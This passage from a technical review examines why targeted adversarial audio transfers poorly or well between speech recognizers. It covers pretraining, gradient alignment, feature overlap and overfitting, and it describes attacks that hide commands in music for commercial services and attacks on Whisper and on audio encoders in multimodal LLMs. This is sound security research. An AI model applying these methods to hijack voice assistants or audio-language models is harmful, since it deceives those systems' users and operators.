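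Distant labels do need larger perturbations on the source model. When Zhang and Wu attacked ResNet-50, the hardest label for an image needed, on average, a perturbation about 1.6 times as large as the easiest. If the perturbation size is capped, an attack on a distant label therefore cannot push as far past the decision boundary. A stronger attack can reduce this disadvantage. With the logit attack by Zhao and colleagues, attacks on the last-ranked label still transferred more than half of the time.

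An unrelated sentence is usually both a precise target and a distant one, so the speech experiments do not separate the effects of precision and distance. Olivier and colleagues could have separated them by making "But" the entire target transcript for the Conformers. The target would still be a single word, but the perturbation would also have to suppress all the speech. If transfer then fell far below 18%, distance would be a large part of the problem.

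### A target of one token

If precision were the main obstacle, a single-token target should transfer well. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried to make Whisper output only its end-of-text token, which would leave the transcript empty. They optimised one 0.64-second sound for each of eight Whisper models and played it before the speech in every test recording. Each sound muted 97.8 to 99.7% of the recordings on the model it was made for, while a random sound had no effect.

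Even so, Raina and colleagues concluded that a sound made for one Whisper model is unlikely to mute another, because each model associates the token with a different sound. Optimising on several models at once could produce a sound that muted all of them. The attack also weakened when the model's weights stayed the same but the task and the language of the speech changed. On the medium-sized Whisper, a sound that muted 97.8% of English transcriptions muted only 10.5 to 50.7% of recordings when the model translated French, German, Russian or Korean into English.

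"End of text" is an unusually hard target for other reasons. No sound in ordinary speech stands for it, so two models are unlikely to learn the same one, whereas both have to learn what "but" sounds like. Each adversarial sound also had to work on every recording, which is harder than fitting a perturbation to one. Still, the result shows that a short target does not guarantee transfer. The attacks in *Hearing the Unspoken* had no target text and still barely affected Whisper, so a less precise target helps only if the receiving model responds to the perturbation at all.

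## Does transfer depend on what the two models learned from their training data?

A receiving model responds to a perturbation only if it relies on some of the same patterns in the sound as the source model. Training does not guarantee this, because a network can learn to transcribe speech well in many different ways. Olivier and colleagues argue that recognizers trained from scratch usually rely on different patterns, and that self-supervised pretraining makes recognizers rely on more of the same ones. If so, this could explain why targeted examples fail between DeepSpeech twins but often succeed between pretrained models.

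### Gradients that point in different directions

In the first-order analysis by Demontis and colleagues, transfer depends on the length of the receiving model's gradient and on the angle between the two models' gradients. For a small step, the share of the effect that carries over is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_s\rVert}\,\cos\theta$$

where $g_s$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the target text's loss on the source and receiving models. This $\rho$ plays the same role as the one in the earlier calculation about DeepSpeech's runner-up transcripts.

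One second of audio has 16,000 samples, so each gradient is a list of 16,000 numbers. Two random directions in 16,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{16{,}000}$, or about 0.008. If two equally sensitive recognizers relied on unrelated patterns, less than 1% of the attack's effect would transfer.

In that calculation, an unrelated sentence started 100 behind the correct transcript in log-probability. If the attack stops once the sentence leads by 2 on the source model, the attack transfers only if $\rho$ is above 0.98. An untargeted attack needs a $\rho$ of only 0.02 if it sets the correct transcript back by 100 on the source model and some wrong transcript started just 2 behind on the receiving model. This may be why untargeted examples transferred so well between the image classifiers that Liu and colleagues studied, even though the classifiers' gradients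 were almost perpendicular.

The formula is exact only for tiny steps. A full attack takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradients change direction as it proceeds, so the average alignment over the path matters more than the alignment at the start. Nafez and colleagues argue that first-order effects still dominate at an SNR of 27 decibels, but their attacks were untargeted and needed less precision.

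### How identical training produces different models

The DeepSpeech models trained with the same seed, data and settings still showed no transfer of unrelated target texts between them. This seems less surprising given an experiment in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021). Summers and Dinneen trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying one source of randomness at a time, with 100 training runs for each. On average, two models disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the starting weights varied, and on 10.5% when only the arithmetic of the graphics-processor library varied. Each model was about 90% accurate, so two models could disagree on at most about 20% of the images.

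The differences in arithmetic are tiny (in one test, they changed the result of a single operation by 0.003%), but training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen trained one network twice with every source of randomness fixed, changing only one starting weight between the runs, by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, one copy was 41% accurate and the other 31%. Both ended at about 90%, but over many such pairs the final models varied roughly as much as models with entirely different starting weights. A small recurrent language model behaved the same way. Introducing randomness only after 50 of the 500 passes hardly reduced the variation.

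If speech recognizers behave like the models that Summers and Dinneen trained, DeepSpeech models with the same seed are probably no more alike than models with different seeds. The same-seed experiment would then be no stricter than one with different seeds, although it appears to be. We could also learn little from it about CTC alignment, because we would have no reason to expect the letter spikes of same-seed models to match more closely. These conclusions are based on an analogy, since Summers and Dinneen trained no speech recognizers.

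But divergence during training cannot fully explain the poor transfer. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, and targeted perturbations transferred well between them. In both fields, models trained on the same data with different seeds probably learn somewhat different functions, but the difference reduces transfer more when the target is a full sentence.

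### Transfer between self-supervised recognizers

Olivier and colleagues took 85 LibriSpeech recordings of 3 to 7 seconds and gave each a target text of similar length, taken from the transcript of another LibriSpeech recording. They optimised the perturbations jointly on two source models, the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and used a third recognizer, the small version of Data2Vec, to decide which version of each perturbation to keep. Data2Vec is also self-supervised, and learns to predict a network's own internal representation of the hidden audio.

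They then played the recordings to 12 other recognizers. The table gives the word-level targeted score for perturbations at the usual loudness (30 decibels) and for louder ones (22 decibels). Libri-Light contains about 60,000 hours of unlabelled audiobook recordings, from the same kind of source as LibriSpeech.

| Receiving model | Audio used for self-supervised pretraining | Score at 30 dB | Score at 22 dB |
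|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Libri-Light | 81% | 96% |
| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech | 66% | 86% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 hours of transcripts | LibriSpeech | 56% | 63% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 100 hours of transcripts | LibriSpeech | 54% | 60% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | LibriSpeech | 51% | 49% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | LibriSpeech | 50% | 62% |
| WavLM Base | Libri-Light, VoxPopuli and GigaSpeech | 22% | 23% |
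| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 20% | 36% |
| M-CTC | None | 8% | 4% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7% | 2% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6% | 1% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 6% | 2% |

The six models pretrained only on LibriSpeech or Libri-Light output more than half of the target words on average. The four models without self-supervised pretraining scored close to zero, and scored even lower when the perturbations were louder. Their scores of 6 to 8% at 30 decibels may therefore be mostly chance overlap between common words.

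The gap between the top six models and the next two, WavLM and the Common Voice model, is probably smaller than it looks. Olivier and colleagues added a language model to a recognizer whenever one was available, and their comparison of scores with and without it includes the top six but not the other two. Without the language model, the top six scored 40 to 64%, which is still at least about twice as high as the other two.

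Pretraining on the same audio cannot fully explain that gap either, because WavLM's pretraining data included Libri-Light, which both source models also used. WavLM also learned to remove noise during pretraining, which may have made it less sensitive to faint perturbations.

The attack did affect the four models at the bottom. Their untargeted scores, which measure how wrong the transcripts were, ranged from 63 to 91%, compared with 100% for every pretrained model. The SpeechBrain Transformer got most of the original words wrong but output almost none of the target text. In terms of the formula, its gradient seems to have been long enough but to have pointed in a different direction.

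These four also differ from the source models in architecture, whereas all the pretrained models use nearly the same architecture as wav2vec 2.0. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of architecture.

### Changing only the pretraining

To separate them, Olivier and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 models with different amounts of pretraining. They used each model in turn as the only source model and scored the results at the character level. The caption of their table labels the rows as source models, but the header labels the columns that way. Their discussion fits the header, because it describes models trained from scratch as poor sources for pretrained models, with scores of 2 to 3%, and those scores are in the columns for the models trained from scratch.

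The table below lists the source models in its rows, and its hours refer to pretraining. All five models learned from the same 960 hours of transcribed speech.

| Source model | Base, 960 h | Large, 960 h | Large, 60,000 h | Base, none | Large, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 960 h | (96%) | 45% | 29% | 8% | 8% |
| Large, 960 h | 47% | (67%) | 25% | 11% | 11% |
| Large, 60,000 h | 45% | 37% | (97%) | 7% | 8% |
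| Base, none | 3% | 2% | 3% | (100%) | 23% |
| Large, none | 3% | 3% | 2% | 19% | (100%) |

When the source and target models were both pretrained, the attack scored 25 to 47% on the target. The score fell to 11% or less when only one was pretrained. When neither was, it was 19 to 23%, close to what two random sentences would score.

The last result could include a little real transfer, because the same perturbations scored only 2 to 3% on pretrained models. But no transfer appeared at the word level, and recording length may explain the difference in character-level scores. This experiment included recordings of up to 14 seconds. If a model still transcribes most of a long recording correctly, its transcript can be much longer than the target text and score close to zero.

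The models trained from scratch were also less accurate, with a WER of 9.1% for Large and 11.3% for Base, although Baevski and colleagues had reached 3.0% with a large model trained from scratch. Because accuracy might itself affect transfer, Olivier and colleagues added two pretrained Base models, one fine-tuned on only ten hours of transcribed speech (11.1% WER) and the other on only one hour (24.5% WER).

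Low accuracy does not protect a pretrained model from perturbations made on other models. Perturbations made on the two pretrained Large models scored 37 to 43% on the less accurate pretrained models, far more than on the models trained from scratch.

The evidence is less clear for source models. Perturbations made on the ten-hour model scored only 6 and 13% on the two pretrained Large models, and those made on the one-hour model scored 3 and 8%, not much better than the 2 to 3% for sources trained from scratch. Olivier and colleagues conclude that both the source and receiving models need self-supervised pretraining for targeted transfer. Their evidence supports this well for the receiving model, but a more accurate source model trained from scratch might have done better than theirs.

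It is also uncertain whether these results extend to other kinds of pretraining. M-CTC learned partly from pseudo-labels, which are transcripts that a recognizer produced for unlabelled audio, and it resisted the attack about as well as the models trained from scratch. This suggests that training on a lot of audio is not enough to make a model vulnerable, and that training it to predict hidden parts of the audio matters. However, M-CTC is also multilingual and much less accurate on clean recordings than the other models, and these differences may explain its resistance.

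### Same data or same weights?

Pretrained models can resemble each other because they were trained on the same recordings, were trained in the same way, or started from the same weights. The full ablation results include enough pairs of models to compare these possibilities.

Shared pretrained weights strongly affect transfer. Olivier and colleagues tested four versions of the Base model that share one pretrained network but differ in the amount of transcribed speech used for fine-tuning. They do not count success between these versions as transfer, but it meets this report's definition. The last column shows how the same perturbations performed on a Large model, which was pretrained separately on the same 960 hours of audio. All scores are at the word level.

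| Fine-tuning data of the source model | 960 h | 100 h | 10 h | 1 h | Large model, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 h | (85%) | 54% | 43% | 34% | 11% |
| 100 h | 49% | (98%) | 60% | 44% | 0% |
| 10 h | 31% | 48% | (98%) | 45% | 0% |
| 1 h | 18% | 25% | 30% | (99%) | 0% |

(The 43% in the first row may be a misprint, since the published table gives exactly the same figure for the character-level score.)

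Adversarial examples made on a model fine-tuned on just one hour of speech still caused its siblings to output a substantial part of the target text. The larger model output almost none of the text, although it was pretrained on the same unlabelled audio. Its size may account for some of the difference, but size was not a factor between Data2Vec Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base, which match in size, pretraining audio and transcribed data. The word-level score between those two was 0% in both directions, so learning from the same data was not enough to make whole words transfer, although the character-level scores of 38% and 21% suggest some partial transfer.

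Perturbations can also transfer without inherited weights. HuBERT Large and HuBERT XLarge were pretrained separately on the same audio with the same method, and perturbations made on HuBERT Large scored 55% at the word level on HuBERT XLarge.

Matching the pretraining data had no consistent effect. Perturbations made on the wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on 60,000 hours of Libri-Light scored 57% at the character level on the Common Voice model. That was higher than on any other receiving model, including the two HuBERT models that also learned from Libri-Light (49% and 52%). Libri-Light consists of audiobooks, while Common Voice consists of short sentences that volunteers record at home. In the main experiment, however, the Common Voice model was among the most resistant of the pretrained models. Perturbations made on it transferred poorly, scoring 8 to 12% on the other pretrained models.

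The amount of pretraining audio may matter more than whether the two models were pretrained on the same data. On Data2Vec models pretrained on LibriSpeech, the source pretrained on 60,000 hours of Libri-Light scored 13 to 19 points higher than a wav2vec 2.0 source pretrained on LibriSpeech. But of all the source models, the attack worked least well on the LibriSpeech one, at 67%, so some of the difference may come from weaker perturbations rather than less similar models.

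### From a public model to its fine-tuned versions

Inherited weights are common because many developers fine-tune a public model instead of training their own. The untargeted attacks by Nafez and colleagues raised the average WER of fine-tuned models to 92.6%, but the average character error rate was 48.3%, so the models still got about half of the characters right. The same perturbations gave a character error rate of about 75% on the public models.

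Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of speeches from the Polish parliament. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, the models' word error rate under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82%, while accuracy on clean speech kept improving. Fine-tuning apparently changes how a model uses its features much more than it changes the features themselves.

A related experiment measures the effect of training data more directly. Nafez and colleagues trained fine-tuned models to resist transferred perturbations, then attacked them with perturbations made on increasingly similar source models. The defended models were trained on Common Voice. One group of source models had the same defensive training on audiobooks, and another had it on the same Common Voice data with a different random seed. The table shows the WER of the defended models.

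| Source of the perturbations | Whisper, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| Public base model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Defended model, audiobooks | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Defended model, same data, different seed | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| Receiving model itself | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

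When both models were fine-tuned on the same data, the attack was about 4.5 points stronger than when the source model was fine-tuned on audiobooks. That closed roughly a third of the gap to a direct attack on the receiving model. About 8 to 9 points of the gap remained, even though the models differed only in their random seed. Attacks transfer much better between these twins than between the DeepSpeech twins, but these twins started from the same pretrained weights, and the attack only had to cause errors, not produce a chosen transcript.

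The defence also supports the gradient account. One version adds perturbations made on the public model to the fine-tuning data, which trains the fine-tuned model to be less sensitive to the directions that affect the public model. For the medium-sized Whisper in Polish, this lowered the WER under attacks made on the public model from 86.7% to 22.4%, but a direct attack on the defended model still raised its WER to 65.8%. Transfer fell as the model lost much of its sensitivity to the public model's directions, even though it remained sensitive to others.

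Nafez and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, and the errors they describe suggest caution about extending their results to them. Under attack, Whisper sometimes produced fluent text unrelated to the audio. For example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. A perturbation can cause such errors by weakening the evidence for the real words, even if the public and fine-tuned models map the perturbation to different sounds. The sibling scores in the wav2vec 2.0 ablation are better evidence that a chosen sentence can at least partly survive fine-tuning. However, they cover only one pretrained network and English audiobooks, so they do not show what happens when a model is fine-tuned on a new language.

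### The feature-overlap hypothesis

Olivier and colleagues explain their results with an idea from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019), a study of image classifiers. Training data contain many patterns, or features, that help to predict the right answer. Some survive small changes to the input, and others are fragile. An attack alters the fragile ones, and it transfers if the receiving model has learned the same fragile features.

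A recognizer can use many different features of speech to identify the same words. Low and high frequencies carry much of the same information, and people can easily follow speech after a filter has removed most frequencies. A recognizer trained only to transcribe needs just enough features to identify the words, so different training runs can learn different ones. In self-supervised pretraining, a network has to predict hidden parts of the audio from the rest, which pushes it to learn almost everything that is predictable. Two networks that each learn nearly all of the useful features must have many in common.

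An invented example shows how the effect of overlap depends on the precision of the target. Suppose speech contains 100 useful features, and each model learns a random selection of them. If each learns 30, a feature that the source model uses has a 30% chance of being in the receiving model too. If each learns 80, the chance is 80%. An attack that relies on a single feature transfers at those same rates. An attack with a more precise target might need five features to be shared, and would transfer in $0.3^5$, or 0.2%, of cases with the smaller selections and $0.8^5$, or 33%, with the larger ones. A moderate increase in overlap could therefore turn almost no targeted transfer into a substantial amount.

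The hypothesis fits several findings, including the partial transfer between models with different self-supervised tasks and the advantage of sources with more pretraining audio. It fits less well with the results for the Common Voice model, which also had self-supervised pretraining but produced perturbations that barely transferred. A symmetrical overlap between two models also could not explain why perturbations made on the 60,000-hour model scored 57% on the Common Voice model, while those made on the Common Voice model scored only 9% on the 60,000-hour model. This asymmetry could arise if a source had few features but its perturbations relied on unusual ones, or if the models differed in sensitivity.

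Nobody has measured the overlap in these models. Olivier and colleagues considered a direct test too difficult and offered a general argument instead. The closest measurement is by Zhang and colleagues, who found that removing the direction shared by several speech encoders' gradients made an untargeted attack much weaker. They did not compare pretrained encoders with encoders trained from scratch.

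Pretraining could also help transfer by smoothing the source model's loss, which Demontis and colleagues associate with better transfer, or by making the receiving model more sensitive to small changes in general. Greater sensitivity alone cannot explain the ablation results, because perturbations made on models trained from scratch scored close to zero on pretrained ones. But it could strengthen the effect of a modest overlap.

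Comparing gradients would help separate these explanations. For a given recording and target text, researchers could compute the gradient of the target's loss on several models and record its length and direction. If feature overlap is the main cause, the cosine similarity between two models' gradients should be clearly higher for pretrained models than for models trained from scratch, and should predict which pairs transfer best. If the cosines are similar but pretrained models have longer gradients, sensitivity would be the better explanation. Researchers should measure the gradients throughout the attack, since two models' gradients could align at the original recording but not at the altered one.

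Guo and colleagues found that perturbations made on several different recognizers transferred to commercial services better than those made on one. They concluded that similar decision boundaries have a limited effect on transfer and that robust features in the perturbation may matter more. But they did not compare models with different training data, and without access to the commercial models, they could not measure how similar those were to the source models. Their conclusion is also compatible with feature overlap, because a perturbation that works on several recognizers probably relies on features they share, which an unfamiliar recognizer is more likely to have learned too.

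### Encoders inside multimodal models

Many newer systems pass the output of an audio encoder to a large language model, which can answer questions about speech, music or the soundtrack of a video. These systems offer another way to test whether perturbations depend on what a particular encoder has learned.

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked three models that process audio, video and text. In one experiment, they optimized a perturbation to change the output of one model's audio encoder as much as possible, then tested it on the other encoders and on PANN, a separate network for recognizing sounds. The table shows the cosine similarity between each encoder's output for the clean and the altered audio, so a lower value means a stronger effect.

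| Encoder used for the attack | VideoLLaMA2 | Qwen 2.5 Omni | Qwen 3 Omni | PANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Hussain and colleagues conclude that the perturbations exploit the features of one specific encoder. The first row supports this, since the attack on VideoLLaMA2 affected that model's own encoder most. The other two rows do not. The perturbation made on Qwen 3 Omni barely affected that model's own encoder and had a larger effect on all the others, as ordinary noise might. (Their discussion mixes up rows and columns for some of these figures. PANN appears only as an encoder under test, so the rows must be the attacked models and the columns the tested encoders.)

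The perturbations were also very loud by the standards of attacks on speech recognizers. The one for VideoLLaMA2 had a scale-invariant SNR of about −2 decibels, so it had more energy than the original sound. At that level, a perturbation could disturb any encoder by drowning out the audio. Hussain and colleagues similarly found that Whisper's errors depended mainly on how much an attack distorted the sound. The attack used to test whether wrong answers transferred between the complete models was too weak to reveal much. It changed 10% of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers and about 4 to 5% of the two Qwen models' correct answers.

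When the encoder stays the same, an attack can control the output without using the language model at all. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, worked with Qwen2-Audio, which contains a Whisper encoder. They optimised one perturbation for many recordings, so that the encoder's output at every moment resembled its output for a spoken command. The full model then produced exactly that command for 73 to 93% of recordings on average, depending on the command, and never did so for random noise. (For one of the three commands, a wake phrase, they also accepted common misspellings.)

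Ziv and colleagues suggest that such a perturbation could affect other systems that reuse the encoder, but they tested only one. Earlier results give reason to doubt this. Olivier and Raj found that targeted examples failed to transfer between two recognizers with shared encoder weights, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images failed to transfer between models with a shared vision network.

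The outcomes may differ because the attacks had different aims. In both failures, the attack optimised the final text, so it only had to change the encoder's output in ways that affected one particular decoder or language model. Ziv and colleagues instead made the encoder's output resemble real speech, which any decoder trained on that encoder should recognise. This would not help with an unfamiliar encoder unless that encoder had learned to represent the perturbation as the same speech.

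## Is the failure partly the fault of the attack?

On a rival view, much of the failure comes from how attackers make their recordings. An attack that adjusts a recording for thousands of steps on one model can exploit quirks that no other model has, even if the models have enough in common for a better perturbation to transfer. In that case, the zero transfer rates between DeepSpeech models are partly due to the attack, and a different method could raise them without any change to the recognizers.

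### Fitting a perturbation to one model

Machine learning calls this problem overfitting. A network that trains for too long on too few examples learns their incidental details and then does badly on new ones. In an attack, the optimiser adjusts the recording while the model stays fixed, so the source model plays the part of the training data and the receiving model is the test. The attack minimises the first of these quantities, but transfer depends on the second:

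$$L\big(f_s(x+\delta),\,t\big) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)\big]$$

Here $f_s$ is the source model, and the average on the right is over the recognizers the attacker might encounter. With one source model, the attack fits 16,000 numbers per second of audio to a training set containing only that model.

The usual remedies for overfitting have counterparts in these attacks. Using several source models is like collecting more data. Olivier and colleagues used a third recognizer to choose which version of each perturbation to keep, which is like stopping training when the error on held-out data is lowest.

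A simplified calculation shows what the first remedy can achieve. Suppose every recognizer's gradient has a part that all recognizers share and a part of its own, that the separate parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared one, and that all gradients are equally long. If the cosine between any two models' gradients is $c$, the average gradient of $K$ source models has this cosine with the gradient of a new model:

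$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c + (1-c)/K}}$$

| Cosine between two models | One source model | Four source models | Unlimited source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Averaging over source models removes the quirks of individual models, but the result can never exceed $\sqrt{c}$. If the models share nothing, adding more source models does not help. Overfitting is compatible with the feature-overlap hypothesis because the overlap limits how well a perturbation can transfer, while the attack determines how close it gets to that limit.

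### The dispute of 2021

In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) blamed poor transfer on "weak features of the target phrases" in the perturbations. Their survey rejected the conclusion that the cause is an inherent property of speech recognizers, which Abdullah and colleagues reached in *SoK* at about the same time.

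To test whether the attack was partly at fault, researchers ran the same kind of gradient attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 but made the perturbations robust to random noise, so that they could not depend on very fine detail. The researchers tried to hide ten commands in a short clip of a song, and five transferred. For those five, 439 recordings worked on the source model.

| Receiving model | Recordings that transferred | Range across the five commands |
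|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | 163 (37%) | 0 to 99% |
| DeepSpeech 0.3.0 | 162 (37%) | 0 to 99% |
| Microsoft's speech service, programming interface | 325 (74%) | 22 to 96% |
| Microsoft's speech service, website | 244 (56%) | 4 to 91% |

One command almost always worked on the later DeepSpeech versions. Two others never did, yet both worked on Microsoft's service, one of them in 95% of attempts. If similarity between models decided the outcome, the later DeepSpeech versions should have been easier to fool. Chen and colleagues concluded that the robustness of the perturbation may matter more than that similarity. It is also possible that Microsoft's recognizer was better at picking out faint speech behind music.

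Their criterion accepted a match in the top ten transcripts for DeepSpeech or the top five for Microsoft's API, which was looser than the exact match in *SoK*. The SNR was only about 4 to 12 decibels, so the perturbations had 6 to 41% as much energy as the song. Because there was one attack per command, the 439 recordings amount to little more than five independent trials.

The main weakness is that Chen and colleagues give no results for the ordinary attack with the same clip, commands and loudness, so we can't tell whether the robustness to noise or the extra loudness made the difference. Guo and colleagues later reported that ordinary DeepSpeech perturbations worked on Microsoft's service in six of 20 cases. Some of the 74% may therefore have needed no special robustness, although Guo and colleagues did not report how loud their recordings were.

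Abdullah and colleagues argued that for a perturbation to transfer, an attacker would have to know all the training settings and predict the randomness of the graphics processors, which they considered unrealistic. The Microsoft results contradict this as a general rule, because Chen and colleagues knew nothing about how Microsoft trained its recognizer.

The recognizers' own properties are also partly to blame. In their later experiments with spoken digits, Abdullah and colleagues used the same attack on every variant, and transfer ranged from 4 to 99% depending on the recognizer and the task, so the attack alone cannot explain the range. *SoK* shows that two standard attacks fail to transfer between DeepSpeech twins when the target is an unrelated sentence. This is consistent with the rival survey's finding that louder perturbations hidden in music can sometimes transfer to other recognizers.

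### Attacking with dropout switched on

A more direct test of overfitting keeps the models fixed and changes only the attack. Olivier and colleagues did this with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Leaving it on during an attack gives the optimiser a slightly different network at every step, so the perturbation can't depend on any one unit.

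In one study, researchers attacked a large wav2vec 2.0 model with and without dropout and tracked the loss on the target text. Without dropout, the loss fell much faster on the source model but was far worse on the receiving models. This is what overfitting to the source model predicts, and the researchers describe it as a better white-box attack "at the cost of all transferability". They suggest that earlier researchers such as Carlini and Wagner attacked without dropout, which would explain why those attacks produced quieter perturbations on the source model.

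The paper plots the comparison for a single recording and gives no transfer rates for the attack without dropout, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect but not its usual size.

Dropout was not enough for models without self-supervised pretraining. Olivier and colleagues also used it in their ablation, but the two wav2vec 2.0 models trained from scratch still produced transcripts of each other's examples that scored about the same as an unrelated sentence would. Dropout may bring a perturbation closer to the ceiling in the calculation above, but that ceiling appears to be very low between these models.

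They also found that examples transferred much better when the attack kept the cap on the perturbation fixed instead of tightening it after each success. But the PGD attack in *SoK* also used a fixed cap, and none of its examples transferred between DeepSpeech models, so a fixed cap is not sufficient either.

An attacker may not need any of these measures if the receiving model starts from the source model's weights and the goal is only to cause transcription errors, as in the attacks by Nafez and colleagues on fine-tuned recognizers.

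### Several source models at once

Guo and colleagues combined three quite different recognizers, DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Google's Lingvo. They used four commands and four-second clips of music to make 20 recordings, which they played to commercial services from Alibaba, Baidu and iFlytek. The table shows the three services' results added together.

| Source of the perturbations | Successes out of 60 |
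|---|---|
| Lingvo alone | 0 |
| DeepSpeech alone | 3 |
| Kaldi alone (*CommanderSong*) | 14 |
| All three, weighted by the size of their gradients | 35 |
| All three, one chosen at random at each step | 41 |

(One of the DeepSpeech results is printed as two out of ten, but the average in the same table fits two out of 20.)

The combination did much better than any of its parts, as the overfitting account predicts. But Guo and colleagues also added noise during the attack, smoothed the gradients and used dropout, which randomly removes parts of the audio. They chose the amount of dropout that worked best on the same services. They report no signal-to-noise ratios, so the combined attack may also have been louder. We cannot tell from these results how much of the gain came from having three source models.

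In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the highest rates of targeted transfer between recognizers. Their method, ZQ-Attack, uses four small source models, two convolutional and two Conformers. They hid ten commands in songs and tested the recordings on 16 other public recognizers. An attack counted as successful only if the transcript matched the command exactly, ignoring capitalization.

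Every command succeeded on every recognizer, at an average SNR of 19.67 decibels. This 100% success rate is generous because a command counted as a success if any one of its recordings worked. On average, 65% of individual recordings transferred, according to an appendix.

| Receiving models | Recordings that transferred, average | SNR, averages by model |
|---|---|---|
| Six convolutional recognizers | 34% | 13 to 17 dB |
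| Six Conformers | 85% | 21 to 25 dB |
| Four Whisper models | 82% | 18 to 24 dB |

Fang and colleagues tried the same recordings on all the receiving models, yet the SNR differs between models, so it apparently covers only the successful recordings.

These results show that targeted attacks can transfer to full-size recognizers of different architectures, including Whisper, which was not among the source models. Similar architecture alone doesn't explain the results. A medium-sized Citrinet, one of the convolutional models, output the command for only 16% of recordings, although the attack had used a smaller Citrinet as a source.

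ZQ-Attack's average success rate was 81% with one source model, 99% with two and 100% with four, and the perturbations made with four were 5.35 decibels quieter than those made with one. Adding source models therefore helped, but the attack usually succeeded with only one, so avoiding overfitting to a single model can't be the main reason that it works.

A more likely reason for ZQ-Attack's better transfer is its starting point. Most attacks start from silence or random noise. ZQ-Attack starts with synthetic speech of the command, mixed into the song just loudly enough for all the source models to recognize it, and then refines this mixture through optimization. Other recognizers might recognize the faint speech even if they share none of the source models' quirks. Fang and colleagues also found that more accurate recognizers output the command more often, which makes sense if they are better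 at recognizing speech behind music.

The recordings also behaved like speech when only part of each was transcribed. Yang and colleagues had detected attacks on DeepSpeech by checking whether part of a recording gives the same words as the matching part of the full transcript. For every command and service, Fang and colleagues had at least one recording that passed this check. Measuring how well the mixture transfers before any optimisation would show how much the rest of the attack contributes.

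Identically trained models would give a cleaner test of whether using several source models helps. Abdullah and colleagues had nine such DeepSpeech models, so one could optimise each perturbation on eight of them and try it on the ninth, keeping the original speech recordings, target texts and cap. Any successes would show that overfitting to a single model had caused some of the original failures. Similar tests on speech denoisers and vision-language models had mostly negative results, so there is reason to be cautious about expecting success.

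### Making the perturbation resemble real speech

Instead of adding source models, an attacker can steer the perturbation towards patterns that many models should recognize. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, argue that ordinary attacks fit the final output of one recognizer too closely. They add a term to the loss:

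$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{attack}} + \beta\,\big(1 - \cos(E(x+\delta),\,E(x_t))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is a real recording of the target sentence, and $E$ is a lower layer of a self-supervised speech model such as WavLM. The term, weighted by $\beta$, favors audio whose basic acoustic features resemble those of $x_t$.

The attacks were made on DeepSpeech 2 with 200 LibriSpeech recordings. They counted as successful on the other recognizers when more than half of the characters differed from the original text. Although the attacks had target texts, this criterion measures only untargeted transfer.

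| Attack | SNR | Alibaba | iFlytek | Whisper-large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's | 8.84 dB | 12.5% | 26% | 29.5% |
| The same with the added term | 8.83 dB | 38.5% | 62% | 60% |
| An attack made robust to playback in a room | 7.62 dB | 22% | 36.5% | 38.5% |
| The same with the added term | 8.06 dB | 40.5% | 64.5% | 60% |

The first two rows differ in loudness by only 0.01 decibels, so this comparison controls for loudness better than any other in the literature on overfitting. The success rate at least doubled on all three recognizers. It also rose with the room-robust attack, even though the new perturbations were slightly quieter. A third attack improved as well, but the added term made its perturbations almost 2 decibels louder.

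Comparing the first and third rows nearly tests the claim by Chen and colleagues that robustness improves transfer. The robust attack raised success by about 9 to 11 percentage points, but its perturbations were also 1.2 decibels louder, which means they had about a third more energy.

Jin and colleagues interpret the gains as reduced overfitting. They found that lower layers of the speech models worked better than higher ones, which they attribute to basic acoustic patterns being more consistent across recognizers. But the new term also uses a second model trained on a huge amount of unlabelled audio. The gains could come from features this model shares with the receiving recognizers, much as with pretrained source models. Adding traces of another sentence may also disturb a transcript as a second speaker would. Scoring the transcripts against the target text would help show whether the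 added speech patterns transfer or merely interfere.

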